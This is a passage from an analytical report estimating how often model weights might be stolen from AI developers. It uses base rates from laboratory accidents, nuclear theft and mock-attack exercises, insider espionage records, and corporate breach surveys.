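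The wording of the form also affects the results. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of causes that reporters attributed to human factors rose from around 10% to around 25%. Balbontin and colleagues think this may be because the agency added questions in March 2018 that gave specific examples of human factors. Before then, reporters had presumably attributed the same kinds of mistakes to other causes.

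The rate per licence is also hard to interpret, because a licence may cover a large hospital or a small company, and the agency doesn't collect the number of workers or the hours they spend handling microbes. In 2023, private companies held 533 licences and reported four incidents, while universities and other academic facilities held 216 and reported 32. That is 0.8 incidents per 100 licences for the companies and 14.8 for the academic facilities, a nearly twentyfold difference within one country and one reporting system. Companies may be more careful, handle dangerous material less often, or report less readily. Without knowing why the rates differ, it is hard to choose which one to apply to an AI developer.

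### From minor incidents to serious ones

Minor incidents are common enough to count, and their number can be used to predict serious ones if the ratio between the two is stable. For example, if one exposure in 15 leads to an infection, an organisation with 30 exposures should expect two infections.

In Canada, counts of exposure incidents predict moderately serious outcomes reasonably well. From 2016 to 2022, the agency recorded 361 exposure incidents, of which 25 (about 7%) led to a confirmed or suspected infection. At that rate, the 134 incidents in 2023 and 2024 would have led to about nine infections. They led to seven, a difference well within the range of chance.

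The ratio of infections to reports in one reporting system is a poor guide to the ratio in another. American laboratories with select agents must report every possible theft, loss or release, according to the health department inspector general's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018). The CDC received 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of them involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. The American ratio was one infection per 58 reports, compared with one per 14 in Canada. It would have predicted six infections from Canada's 361 incidents, when there were 25. The two countries cover different microbes and use different reporting criteria, so the gap doesn't show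 that American laboratories handle their accidents better.

The worldwide figures are even harder to use. A review cited by Garbuglia and colleagues found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year. Eight were fatal, and procedural errors by staff caused 69.3%. Canada alone averaged between one and four infections a year, depending on whether suspected ones count, and it surely doesn't do a tenth or a quarter of the world's laboratory work. The worldwide count must therefore be missing most infections. It also has no denominator, so it can help identify causes but can't be used to calculate rates.

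Minor incidents help much less than they seem to in estimating how often catastrophes happen. Reporters in Canada grade each incident's severity, and none of the 361 was catastrophic. By the rule of three, the share of incidents that are catastrophic could still be as high as 3/361. With 361 incidents in seven years, the upper limit is 3/7, or about 0.43, catastrophes a year. Someone who knew only that Canada had gone seven years without a catastrophe would calculate the same limit, because the number of incidents cancels out. Minor incidents improve the estimate only if the catastrophic share comes from another source, such as a longer record, or if analysts can observe the steps between a minor incident and a catastrophe one at a time.

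A stable ratio also requires minor and serious incidents to have the same causes, and in Canada the causes differ somewhat. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) compares the 36 people who were infected between 2016 and 2024 with the 1,022 who were exposed but stayed well. Six of the 663 people exposed by inhalation became infected, compared with seven of the 12 exposed by swallowing. At these ratios, halving the number of people exposed by inhalation would cut total exposures by almost a third but prevent only three of the 36 infections. A laboratory that judged its progress by total exposures would therefore overestimate how much it had reduced infections.

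Some of that contrast is probably because some exposures are easier to notice than others. A technician who opens the wrong dish on an open bench knows at once that everyone nearby may have inhaled something, whereas someone who swallows a few bacteria may find out only by falling ill. The route was unknown in 11 of the 36 infections. The numbers are small, and Tran and colleagues describe most of the differences as weak to moderate.

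Incident counts also don't show how much incidents vary in severity. Most exposures affect one to three people, but one in Canada in 2022 exposed 47. In 2019, a veterinary institute in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria into the air, and by November 2020 the city had reported 10,528 cases. That release caused several hundred times as many infections as Canada has recorded from laboratory exposures in nine years, and no ratio based on Canadian exposures would have predicted it.

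For an AI developer, intrusions that stop a step or two short of the weights are much better evidence about weight theft than a large number of fraudulent emails.

### What carries over to AI developers

The laboratory finding that applies best to AI developers is the role of human error. People reporting Canada's exposure incidents in 2024 cited human factors in 62% of them, and most of the people exposed since 2016 were trained technicians. AI developers also depend on skilled people following tedious rules under time pressure. Anthropic had an accident of this kind in March 2026, when it left documents open to the public. Laboratory rates are a better guide to such accidental exposures than to theft.

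Accident rates at pathogen laboratories also depend heavily on how many laboratories are counted. Garbuglia and colleagues report worldwide counts of BSL-4 laboratories ranging from 43 to 110. For the United States in 2008, one source listed 12, some of them unfinished or unconfirmed, while government auditors listed five. The same number of escapes could therefore give rates that differ by more than a factor of two, even though these buildings are hard to overlook. The disagreement over which companies are frontier developers is no worse, and a regulator could settle it by issuing licences, as Canada did for pathogen laboratories.

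A reporting law for AI developers would probably make their record look worse at first. If it worked as Canada's has, the count would rise as companies learned what to report and inspectors found old incidents that nobody had filed. A regulator that punished the first companies to show an increase would discourage the others from reporting. Kanabrocki, a biosafety expert quoted in CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*, favoured removing workers' exposures from the American system for reporting thefts, losses and releases, because exposures are bound to happen occasionally and staff would report them more freely if they weren't grouped with theft. Employees at an AI company might likewise be more willing to report a misplaced file if the form didn't treat it as a suspected crime.

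Escapes from laboratories are easier to detect than thefts of model weights. When Merler and colleagues simulated the escape of a pandemic flu strain from a laboratory in the Netherlands, they found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. In most runs, people fell ill and doctors could trace the illness back to the laboratory. Stealing weights makes nobody ill, so the chance that a theft goes undetected is probably much higher.

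The biggest difference between a pathogen escape and a theft of model weights is that nobody is trying to cause the escape. An accident usually requires several safeguards to fail at once, while an intruder can get past them one at a time. Suppose a site has three safeguards, each of which independently fails on 1% of days. All three fail together on one day in a million, so the chance of an accident is about 0.04% a year. An intruder who can get past one safeguard and wait there until the next one fails needs only three separate bad days, and has a 71% chance of getting through within a year. A site with a low accident rate may therefore still have a high rate of theft if a patient thief targets it.

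Laboratories have had few such thieves, at least in Canada. Since March 2018, facilities there have been able to report a stolen microbe as a separate kind of incident. By the end of 2022, the agency had received one such report, about a student who had threatened to steal something, and found that no theft had taken place. Zero thefts in nearly 5,000 licence-years gives an upper bound of about 0.06% per licence per year, although a few vials went missing and a thief might have taken one. Applying that bound to AI developers would be a mistake, because most Canadian licences cover fairly ordinary microbes, such as a hospital's cultures of *Staphylococcus aureus*, which are of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

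## Theft, sabotage and attack exercises at nuclear sites

Nuclear sites are the closest physical parallel to a company with valuable model weights, because some thieves have tried to steal bomb-grade uranium, while few want a hospital's bacteria. Highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the metal is the isotope uranium-235, takes large industrial plants to produce. Yet 18.5 kilograms is potentially enough for a bomb, and a thief could carry that much in a car. Whoever steals it skips the hardest step in making a bomb, much as someone who copies weights skips the training run. Either theft could do enormous harm, and the owner would have little hope of getting the asset back.

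The parallel is weaker on detection because copying weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves nothing missing. Even uranium thefts can go unnoticed, though. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan mention thefts from bulk-processing plants where nobody knew any material was missing.

### The international record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has slipped out of regulatory control. It held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, including 730 thefts and attempted thefts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The table shows how the IAEA sorts them by intent. Its last column gives the incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which the IAEA (2019) published for the years up to 2018. (It leaves out plutonium in smoke detectors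 and neutron sources.)

| Group | All incidents, 1993–2025 | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, 1993–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| I: confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use | 359 (8%) | 14 |
| II: intent unknown | 1,120 (24%) | 4 |
| III: trafficking or malicious use unlikely or ruled out | 3,147 (68%) | 19 |

Most of these incidents had little to do with nuclear weapons. Only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The others involved radioactive sources used in industry and medicine, contaminated scrap and similar items. Of the 20 thefts that states reported in 2024, 18 were of industrial sources in the two least dangerous categories, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Thieves may take such devices just for their scrap value.

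States report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything in 2025. The yearly total still rose from 147 to 236, which the IAEA attributes to late reports. Earlier jumps have similar explanations. The count of innocent incidents rose between 2003 and 2005, when countries were installing more radiation detectors at borders and scrapyards. The 2006 peak came from one country changing what it reported.

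When nobody has noticed that material is missing, it enters the database only if somebody finds it. By 2018, the IAEA had recorded repeated finds of highly enriched uranium in scrap metal, the latest in 2014. Scrapyard detectors can pick up uranium's radiation, but stolen copies of model weights emit no such signal, so they would be found much less often.

### Looking for a denominator

The IAEA doesn't divide its counts by any measure of exposure, but thefts in transit can be roughly compared with the number of shipments. About 400 of the 730 thefts, or 12 a year, happened during authorised transport. The IAEA's *International Conference on the Safe and Secure Transport* gives an estimate of 20 million shipments a year, which works out to one theft per 1.6 million shipments. The true rate may be higher, because the shipment estimate is worldwide but the theft count includes only thefts that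 some countries chose to report. The rate covers hospital supplies as well as uranium.

The count for bomb-grade material is more relevant and much harder to divide. Group I has 14 such incidents in 26 years, about one every two years worldwide. If 500 sites had held such material throughout, the rate would be 0.1% per site per year. If only 100 had, and all 37 incidents in the table came from thefts, it would be 1.4%. (Both numbers of sites are assumptions for illustration.)

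Even this thirteenfold range depends on counting each incident as one theft. In some cases there were signs that the seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stock, so a seizure of a few grams may reveal a theft of kilograms, and several seizures may come from one theft. Group I also includes frauds in which the seller had no such material.

Seizures of kilograms of nuclear material are less ambiguous to count, and the last one was in 1994. By the rule of three, 31 years without another gives an upper bound of about 10% a year for such a seizure anywhere in the world. If the authorities intercept and report only 30% of such thefts, the upper bound for thefts is 32% a year. Starting the count just after the last seizure also makes seizures look slightly rarer than they are. The IAEA's count therefore can't give a usable rate of theft per site.

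### Insiders

In 1998, well into that quiet period, a group of employees at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov had stolen 1.5 kilograms from a plant in Podolsk, Russia, where he had worked for many years. The IAEA's figures don't include his theft because they begin in 1993.

Bunn and Sagan take both cases as examples of a general pattern. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were also behind the unexplained thefts, because nobody noticed the material being removed.

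The pattern is strong evidence that insiders matter, but it doesn't show that outsiders can be ignored. Even if twenty solved cases all involved insiders, outsiders could still be behind about 14% of thefts. Solved cases may also be unrepresentative, since investigators can question every employee but not every stranger. Fences and armed guards deter outsiders, which raises insiders' share of the remaining thefts. That share should be lower at an AI developer, because outsiders can steal model weights over the internet, which is impossible with uranium.

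Most of the guide explains why organisations fail to anticipate insider threats. Organisations that think of their staff as a carefully screened elite praise their loyalty so often that managers come to believe disloyal people work only elsewhere. Managers also trust background checks too much. The checks can miss people who turn to theft later, as Smirnov did after years on the job, and honest employees who are forced to help. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers at a bank in Northern Ireland, forced the managers to open a vault that required both of them, and stole £26 million.

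Colleagues often see warning signs and fail to report them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report such remarks, but apparently none did. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. At other organisations, managers have given troublesome staff good reviews so that another department would take them.

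One study that Bunn and Sagan cite found that 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. Prevention is still difficult because many harmless employees worry their colleagues too. Suppose that five of a company's 5,000 employees are saboteurs and that 10% of the others also cause concern. The company would have to look into about 500 people, and only about one in a hundred of them would be a saboteur.

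Insiders also know the gaps in the defences. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff leaving the uranium vault passed through two radiation detectors, a sensitive American one and a weaker Russian one. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the American detector, so the guards switched it off. Everyone who worked there knew that a thief would face only the weaker detector on Thursdays, but an outside auditor who tested both detectors on a Monday would have found nothing wrong.

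Many nuclear sites plan only for an insider acting alone, although conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database the guide cites. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most rated a lone insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to a group.

### Choosing the attacker to defeat

American nuclear security rules start from a description of an attacker, called the design basis threat, rather than a rate of attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian sites, writes the description and requires each site to be able to defeat that attacker. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025, the description covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. Power plants must be able to stop such attackers from causing a release of radiation. The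 two fuel factories that handle bomb-grade uranium must also be able to stop them from stealing it.

This kind of standard is suited to threats whose frequency nobody can measure. A plant that has gone 40 years without an attack can't argue that attacks are too rare to prepare for, and its designers have a specific threat to design against.

The regulator still has to decide how strong an attacker to assume, which involves judgements about likelihood and cost. Lyman (2026) recounts in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC increased the assumed size of the attacking force after 11 September 2001. It did so because its view of what terrorists might attempt had changed. The record of attacks on reactors was the same, since no nuclear plant was targeted that day. The NRC never required defences against jets or drones. Lyman, who works on nuclear safety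 at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that the industry fought the stronger requirements because of their cost.

Like the NRC's standard, each of RAND's security levels specifies an attacker that a system should withstand. Both also describe success in words, and the NRC's "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" is no easier to turn into a probability than RAND's "can likely thwart". But RAND offers five levels and lets developers choose among them, while the NRC chooses the attacker and makes its standard binding.

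The two also differ in how much they require of a private company. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff wanted test attacks to stay "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". RAND's top two levels require a company to withstand the operations of hostile states, which would be difficult without government help.

Such a standard also depends on what counts as a defeat. According to Lyman, the NRC has proposed a rule under which a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island would not count as sabotage if the public's radiation doses stayed within set limits. A plant could then meet the standard without improving its defences.

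### Mock attacks

The NRC stages mock attacks to check whether a site can defeat the assumed attacker. It has run these force-on-force exercises at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and it visits each site every three years.

Under the procedure in force in 2025, inspectors first spent a week at the site, where they toured it, studied its defence plan and discussed possible attacks using a model of the buildings. They wrote scenarios aimed at the site's weak points with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A team of mock attackers then had two weeks to plan and rehearse.

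The mock attack took place during a second week on site, with laser equipment and blank ammunition in place of live weapons. At a power plant, the attackers tried to reach a "target set" and simulate its destruction. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

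An exercise was "ineffective" if the attackers got the whole target set, and "marginal" if they got only part of it. In 2025 the NRC inspected 18 sites and completed 33 exercises, having cancelled three because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC reports results by exercise and does not name the plants that failed, so the two failures could have been at one site or two.

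Two failures in 33 exercises is 6%, with a 95% range from about 0.7% to 20%. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective (1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2 by year). If each of those years had 18 inspections with two exercises each, as 2025 did before the cancellations, the failure rate would be eight in 288, or about 3%. The pandemic disrupted part of that period, so the true rate is probably a little higher. Lyman estimates that 5% to 10% of plants fail each year, which is consistent with this rate because each plant had two chances to fail.

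The early results were far worse. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of them (47%) had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Defences have clearly improved since then, and repeated testing is a plausible reason.

### From a failed exercise to a yearly rate

Like the break-in tests of AI companies, these exercises measure how likely a defence is to fail once an attack is under way, but not how often attacks happen. Multiplying that probability by an upper bound on the rate of attacks gives a much tighter limit on successful attacks than a clean record alone. Suppose that no armed group has assaulted an American reactor in the 25 years since September 2001. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 95 reactors, which would give about 2,400 reactor-years without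 an attack. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of attacks is then 0.13% per reactor per year. If 6% of attacks succeed, the bound for successful attacks is 0.008% a year, or one in 13,000. Without the exercises, establishing a bound that low would take a clean record of about 40,000 reactor-years.

The same 6% failure rate would be alarming at a company that faces ten serious attempts a year, because it would mean a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. Nuclear plants can tolerate an occasional failed exercise because hardly anyone attacks them, but an AI developer can't assume that attacks will be so rare.

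Multiplying the two numbers also ignores the fact that attackers consider defences when they choose targets. Al-Qaeda's planners considered a nuclear plant near New York for the September 2001 attacks but decided against it, partly because they thought the airspace above it would be defended. Lyman points out that they were wrong. Their mistaken belief helped prevent an attack. If the weakness had been public knowledge, there might have been more attacks, and each would have been more likely to succeed.

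### What announced exercises hide

Staff at the site know when the mock attack will happen. The inspectors also give the site's owner the attackers' detailed plan so that staff can prepare the simulation. According to the NRC, the owner can use the weeks before the exercise to object to parts of the scenario it finds unrealistic. The test therefore depends on keeping the plan from the guards who will defend the site during the exercise.

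Y-12, a government weapons site in Tennessee, stores enough bomb-grade uranium for thousands of warheads. In 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the site's security contractor had cheated in attack exercises for years. Managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many would come. They also swapped in their best-prepared guards and kept extra ones on standby. Several participants said that defenders had disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in the exercises.

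In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12. They set off several alarms, but the guards were used to false alarms because a new system produced ten times as many as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the uranium building heard hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work. Guards who are expecting an attack don't make that mistake, so an announced exercise is a poor measure of how alert they are on an ordinary night. The Department of Energy runs Y-12 and tests it separately from the NRC's exercises, so these episodes show how results like the NRC's could be false without showing that they are.

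The NRC's mock attackers are also not fully independent of the nuclear industry. The industry's lobbying group manages one of the two teams that attack power plants, and two plant operators manage the other, although inspectors and military advisers oversee both. The NRC has also decided to stop staging certain tactics that real attackers could use, such as entering through narrow unattended openings, because they are hard to simulate fairly. Inspectors will assess those routes in other ways.

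The exercises also mostly test a threat that has rarely occurred, an armed assault intended to cause a meltdown. Trusted employees committed the known thefts, and there is no comparable failure rate for insiders. The exercises don't cover computer intrusions either, because the NRC inspects cybersecurity separately. Those inspections produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025, although they made up only 26 of the 285 completed inspection procedures. That is about 20 times as many findings per procedure as in all other areas combined. Nearly all of the year's findings were minor, and the NRC expects the number to fall as these fairly new programmes mature. Even so, cybersecurity was the weakest area, and it is the most relevant to protecting model weights, which are computer files.

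The published series of exercise results may end soon. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, the commissioners agreed to give plant owners a greater role in writing the scenarios and to change how inspectors describe the outcomes. After the current three-year cycle, the agency will only observe exercises that the plants run themselves. NRC staff had argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and that pauses and simulations can distort results. Both complaints are reasonable, and plant staff may well learn more from an exercise they needn't fear failing. But the NRC staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes. The plants would be designing the tests of their own defences, and nobody outside the agency could calculate a failure rate.

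## Espionage by insiders and intrusions into large organisations

The most likely thieves of model weights are employees, who could copy them or help someone else do so, and hackers, who could reach them over the network. The mock attacks at nuclear plants cover neither route, but both have long records outside AI. Dividing the number of known American spies by the number of people with US security clearances gives a rate for insiders. Intrusions are far more common, but the number of organisations at risk is harder to determine.

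### Americans caught spying

In 1985, American authorities arrested a record eleven citizens for espionage. One of them, the Navy radioman John Walker, had been spying for 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding a research centre on personnel security, which keeps a database of American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes the 209 people in the database and groups them by when they began spying. They include some who tried to spy and failed, and others who fled, died or struck a plea bargain before a court could convict them of espionage.

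| Began spying | People | People per year | Caught before passing anything on | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 2.1 | 9% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 7.4 | 39% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 2.6 | 28% | 18% |

An unusual number of young servicemen tried to sell secrets for money in the 1980s, and most of them failed. Projecting that decade's rate of espionage forward would have given nearly three times as many spies as Herbig found in the next 26 years. The rate has not been stable, even in a population of millions.

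The denominator is the number of people with security clearances, which permit them to see classified information. *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts it at 4,249,053 in 2015, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) gives just over 4 million for 2016. Figures from before 2010 are guesswork, because the government began counting systematically only that year, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015).

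Of the 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time. If there were 4 million clearance holders throughout those 26 years, or 104 million person-years, then about 0.36 clearance holders began spying per million person-years. The rate would be 0.47 with 3 million holders and 0.28 with 5 million. Chance variation in the number of cases would alone give a similar range, from 0.27 to 0.46.

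Some clearance holders have no access to classified information. When the number of holders fell by 635,000 in 2014, the number with actual access fell by only 164,000. The difference is about 9% of all holders at the peak, so excluding people without access would raise the rate slightly.

Staff who work on a frontier model are more like people with Top Secret clearances than clearance holders in general. Twenty-six of the 37 spies held a Top Secret clearance, an average of one new spy a year. At the start of the 2016 fiscal year, 1.36 million people had that clearance. If that number had been constant throughout the period, the rate would be 0.74 new spies per million person-years, twice the rate for all clearances.

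### Scaling the rate to an AI developer

For a developer with 5,000 staff, the espionage rate for all clearance holders gives a 0.18% chance per year that someone begins spying and is eventually exposed. The rate for Top Secret holders gives 0.37%. Both figures cover espionage of any kind, including attempts, and a spy at an AI company might take research notes rather than model weights.

AI developers' record suggests a much higher rate. The strict count for the five American companies includes one insider who took secrets, Linwei Ding at Google, in 19 developer-years. Assuming each company had an average of 5,000 staff with access to valuable AI work (Google employs far more people in total), that is one case in 95,000 person-years, or about 10 per million. This is roughly 30 times the rate among clearance holders. An estimate based on one case is very uncertain, but even the lower end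 of the 90% range (about 2 to 41 per million, using the Jeffreys prior) is five times the rate among clearance holders.

Some of that gap may come from how the cases were chosen, because people started counting insiders at AI developers partly as a result of cases like Ding's. But selection probably doesn't explain all of it. At the rate among clearance holders, five companies of that size would have had only about a 3% chance of having even one known spy in the period.

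Another way to scale the rate is to start from espionage against companies. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, more than 20 times Herbig's total for nearly the same years. Nowrasteh included foreigners, and about two thirds of the offences against the government in his data were violations of arms export law. Some of those offenders were selling weapons to drug cartels, which has little to do with stealing secrets.

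The victims were companies in 16.3% of cases, which is about 240 spies, or eight a year. The size of the workforce at risk is hard to estimate, so the three figures used here are assumptions. If the workforce at risk were 100 million private-sector workers, eight spies a year would give our developer of 5,000 employees a yearly risk of 0.04%. But foreign governments have little use for most companies' secrets. If all the cases came from firms with 5 million employees between them, the risk would be 0.8%, and with 1 million employees it would be 4%. The highest of these risks is close to the AI developers' record of one case in 19 developer-years, or about 5% a year.

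The espionage rate for the whole population doesn't help estimate the risk from insiders, because most people have no secrets to sell. The Cato Institute, which published Nowrasteh's study, puts that rate at about 1 in 6.5 million people a year. This is lower than the rate for clearance holders, even though the government has screened only the clearance holders.

### Spies nobody has caught

Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more cases, including some the government has not made public and others nobody has uncovered. Some known cases stayed hidden from the public for many years. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several government agencies, began working for Cuba in 1983, but the public did not learn of it until 2013. She also recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for Cuba for 17 years. Walter Kendall Myers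 of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years.

The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% to 18%, which Herbig calls heartening. Part of the fall is due to the data ending in 2015. Somebody who began in 2012 couldn't have been counted as a five-year spy, and those who began in the 1990s and were still spying in 2015 aren't counted at all. Late discoveries alone probably don't change the rate very much, though. Finding another twelve long-serving spies from the latest group would raise its total from 67 to 79.

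Spies who are never caught could change the estimate far more, and conviction counts can't show how many there are. If the authorities eventually expose 30% of spies, the true rate among clearance holders is 1.2 per million and the yearly risk for 5,000 staff is 0.6%. If they expose 10%, the risk is 1.8%. The same correction has to apply to Ding's case, however, because multiplying the government's rate by ten and comparing it with the uncorrected record of AI companies would make the difference between them look much smaller than it is.

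### Weaker vetting

Clearance holders go through checks that few companies could copy. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, explains in *Control & Computer Security* (Kelly and Shlegeris) that investigators sometimes review an applicant's life back to their eighteenth birthday and talk to neighbours. The checks continue after hiring. Each agency also has a separate team that assumes some staff are already disloyal and looks for them. Staff in the most secret offices may not bring in a phone or work from home.

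Kelly thinks security at many technology companies hasn't caught up with the value of what they're building. An AI developer should therefore expect a higher rate of insider espionage than the government's, but it is hard to say how much higher. Kelly doesn't believe anybody knows whether the American government is better or worse at stopping insiders than companies or other governments. Nobody has compared vetted and unvetted staff with access to the same secrets, so any multiplier for weak vetting is a guess.

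Vetting also covers only people who need a clearance. In the latest group, 43% of spies had no clearance when they began spying. Of the 62 such spies across the whole period, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, and five stole classified material. Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a company that transcribed secret congressional testimony. His job included tearing up classified pages and putting them in a dumpster, but he took some home and offered them to the Soviet Union. An AI developer that counts only the engineers with access to its weights may overlook someone in a similar position.

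Departing staff can also take secrets with them. Jeffrey Charlton retired from the aerospace company Lockheed in 1989, unhappy with the terms, and took classified documents on Navy programmes. He later offered to sell them for $100,000. AI researchers often move between companies and take what they remember with them. The risk is smaller for weights, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, but an employee could still copy them before leaving and try to sell them later, as Charlton did with the documents.

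### How many people should have access

Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on securing weights, made a much more pessimistic calculation. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he argued that no head of a frontier developer has 50 employees whom they are at least 98% confident wouldn't steal the weights. If 50 people had full access and each had a 98% chance of not leaking the weights, the chance that none of them would leak is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%.

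The arithmetic is correct if the 50 decisions are independent, but a 2% chance per person is far above the rate in the espionage record. Spread over five years of employment, it is 0.4% a year. Among the 1.36 million people with Top Secret clearances, that would produce about 5,400 new spies a year, while the database contains one a year. Even if the authorities exposed only one spy in 100, Nevo's figure would be more than 50 times too high.

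His argument works better as a point about trust, because a chief executive may be unable to get beyond 98% confidence in a particular colleague even if hardly any colleagues are thieves. Weights are also unusually tempting to steal. Nevo values them at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and he expects outsiders to try bribery, extortion and appeals to ideology. Most clearance holders don't have access to any single file worth that much, so the rate of espionage among people with access to weights could be well above the average for everyone with a clearance.

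Whatever the rate per person, limiting access reduces the number of people a foreign service can usefully recruit. If 50 people can read the weights instead of 5,000, and nothing else changes, a yearly risk of 5% falls to 0.05%. In practice it would fall by less, because a foreign service would concentrate on those 50. Many spies have also worked through an accomplice, so someone outside the group could still recruit a friend within it. In Herbig's latest group, friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27 people who were recruited by someone else, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 16.

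### Foreign approaches to defence contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees security at companies that do classified work for the US government. Its 2026 report on foreign threats draws on more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). The agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents from these reports in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology. DCSA vets around 10,000 companies, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, so there were about 0.29 incidents per company that year.

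Most of these incidents are approaches. In the largest category (28%), foreigners cultivated experts by asking for a consultation or a peer review, or by inviting them to a conference. The most common first contact was an email (30%), followed by an academic CV (15%) and a form on the company's website (14%). Under the definitions used for AI developers, only some of these approaches would count as attempts, because a person who sends a CV has not yet tried to access anything. The total also includes hackers' attacks on contractors' networks, so the incidents vary widely in severity.

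The report shows who approaches contractors and how. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of the reporting and the Near East for 19%, and the targets included AI-enabled software. But we can't estimate the number of losses from the number of approaches without knowing how many succeed. If one in 1,000 succeeded, a contractor would have a 0.03% chance of a loss each year. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 3%.

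Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. When DCSA (2026) announced the previous edition in January, it warned that foreign intelligence services were increasingly using CVs and job applications. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* reports that by the next edition, the cultivation of experts had replaced CVs as the leading method. Spies may have changed their approach, or contractors may have become more alert to one kind of contact than to another.

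*Industrial Security* (2026), by the US government's auditors, GAO, reports that DCSA conducted over 4,600 security reviews of contractors in fiscal 2025 and documented over 800 violations. *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026) gives the exact number as 815. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system, and 11.5% involved improper storage. With 10,000 companies, that is about 8 violations per 100 companies a year. The rate is 18 per 100 reviews, but companies may have reported some violations without a review.

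Most of these spills were presumably accidents and may not have involved theft. They still matter to the theft rate, because an intruder who reaches only the ordinary office network can take whatever has leaked onto it. OpenAI's research notes on Slack were exposed in much this way in 2023, and weights on a researcher's laptop would be similarly exposed.

### How often large organisations suffer a breach

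A large company is much more likely than a small one to have some breach each year because it has more ways in. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of giving away a password that lets an intruder in. A company with 100 staff then has about a 10% chance of at least one breach a year, a company with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance. Employees are equally careful at all three companies, and an intruder in one employee's account may still be a long way from anything valuable. A yearly breach probability is therefore of little use without the size of the company and the severity of the breach.

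In 2026 the compliance company Secureframe polled nearly 900 people who attended its cybersecurity summit, most of them connected with American defence contracting. Help Net Security's *Half the defense base still builds security around compliance* (2026) reports that about a quarter had in the past year experienced a supply-chain compromise, in which an intruder gets in through a supplier or its software. The poll didn't record how large each organisation was or how much intruders took, and surveys often lack one or both of these details.

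The quarter may also be wrong for defence contractors in general. People who attend a security summit may work for companies that worry more about security than most, perhaps because of a recent breach. Several respondents could work for the same company, and others were assessors who certify contractors. Secureframe also benefits commercially if contractors worry about security. The figure is therefore weak evidence about companies that did not attend, though it may still be accurate.

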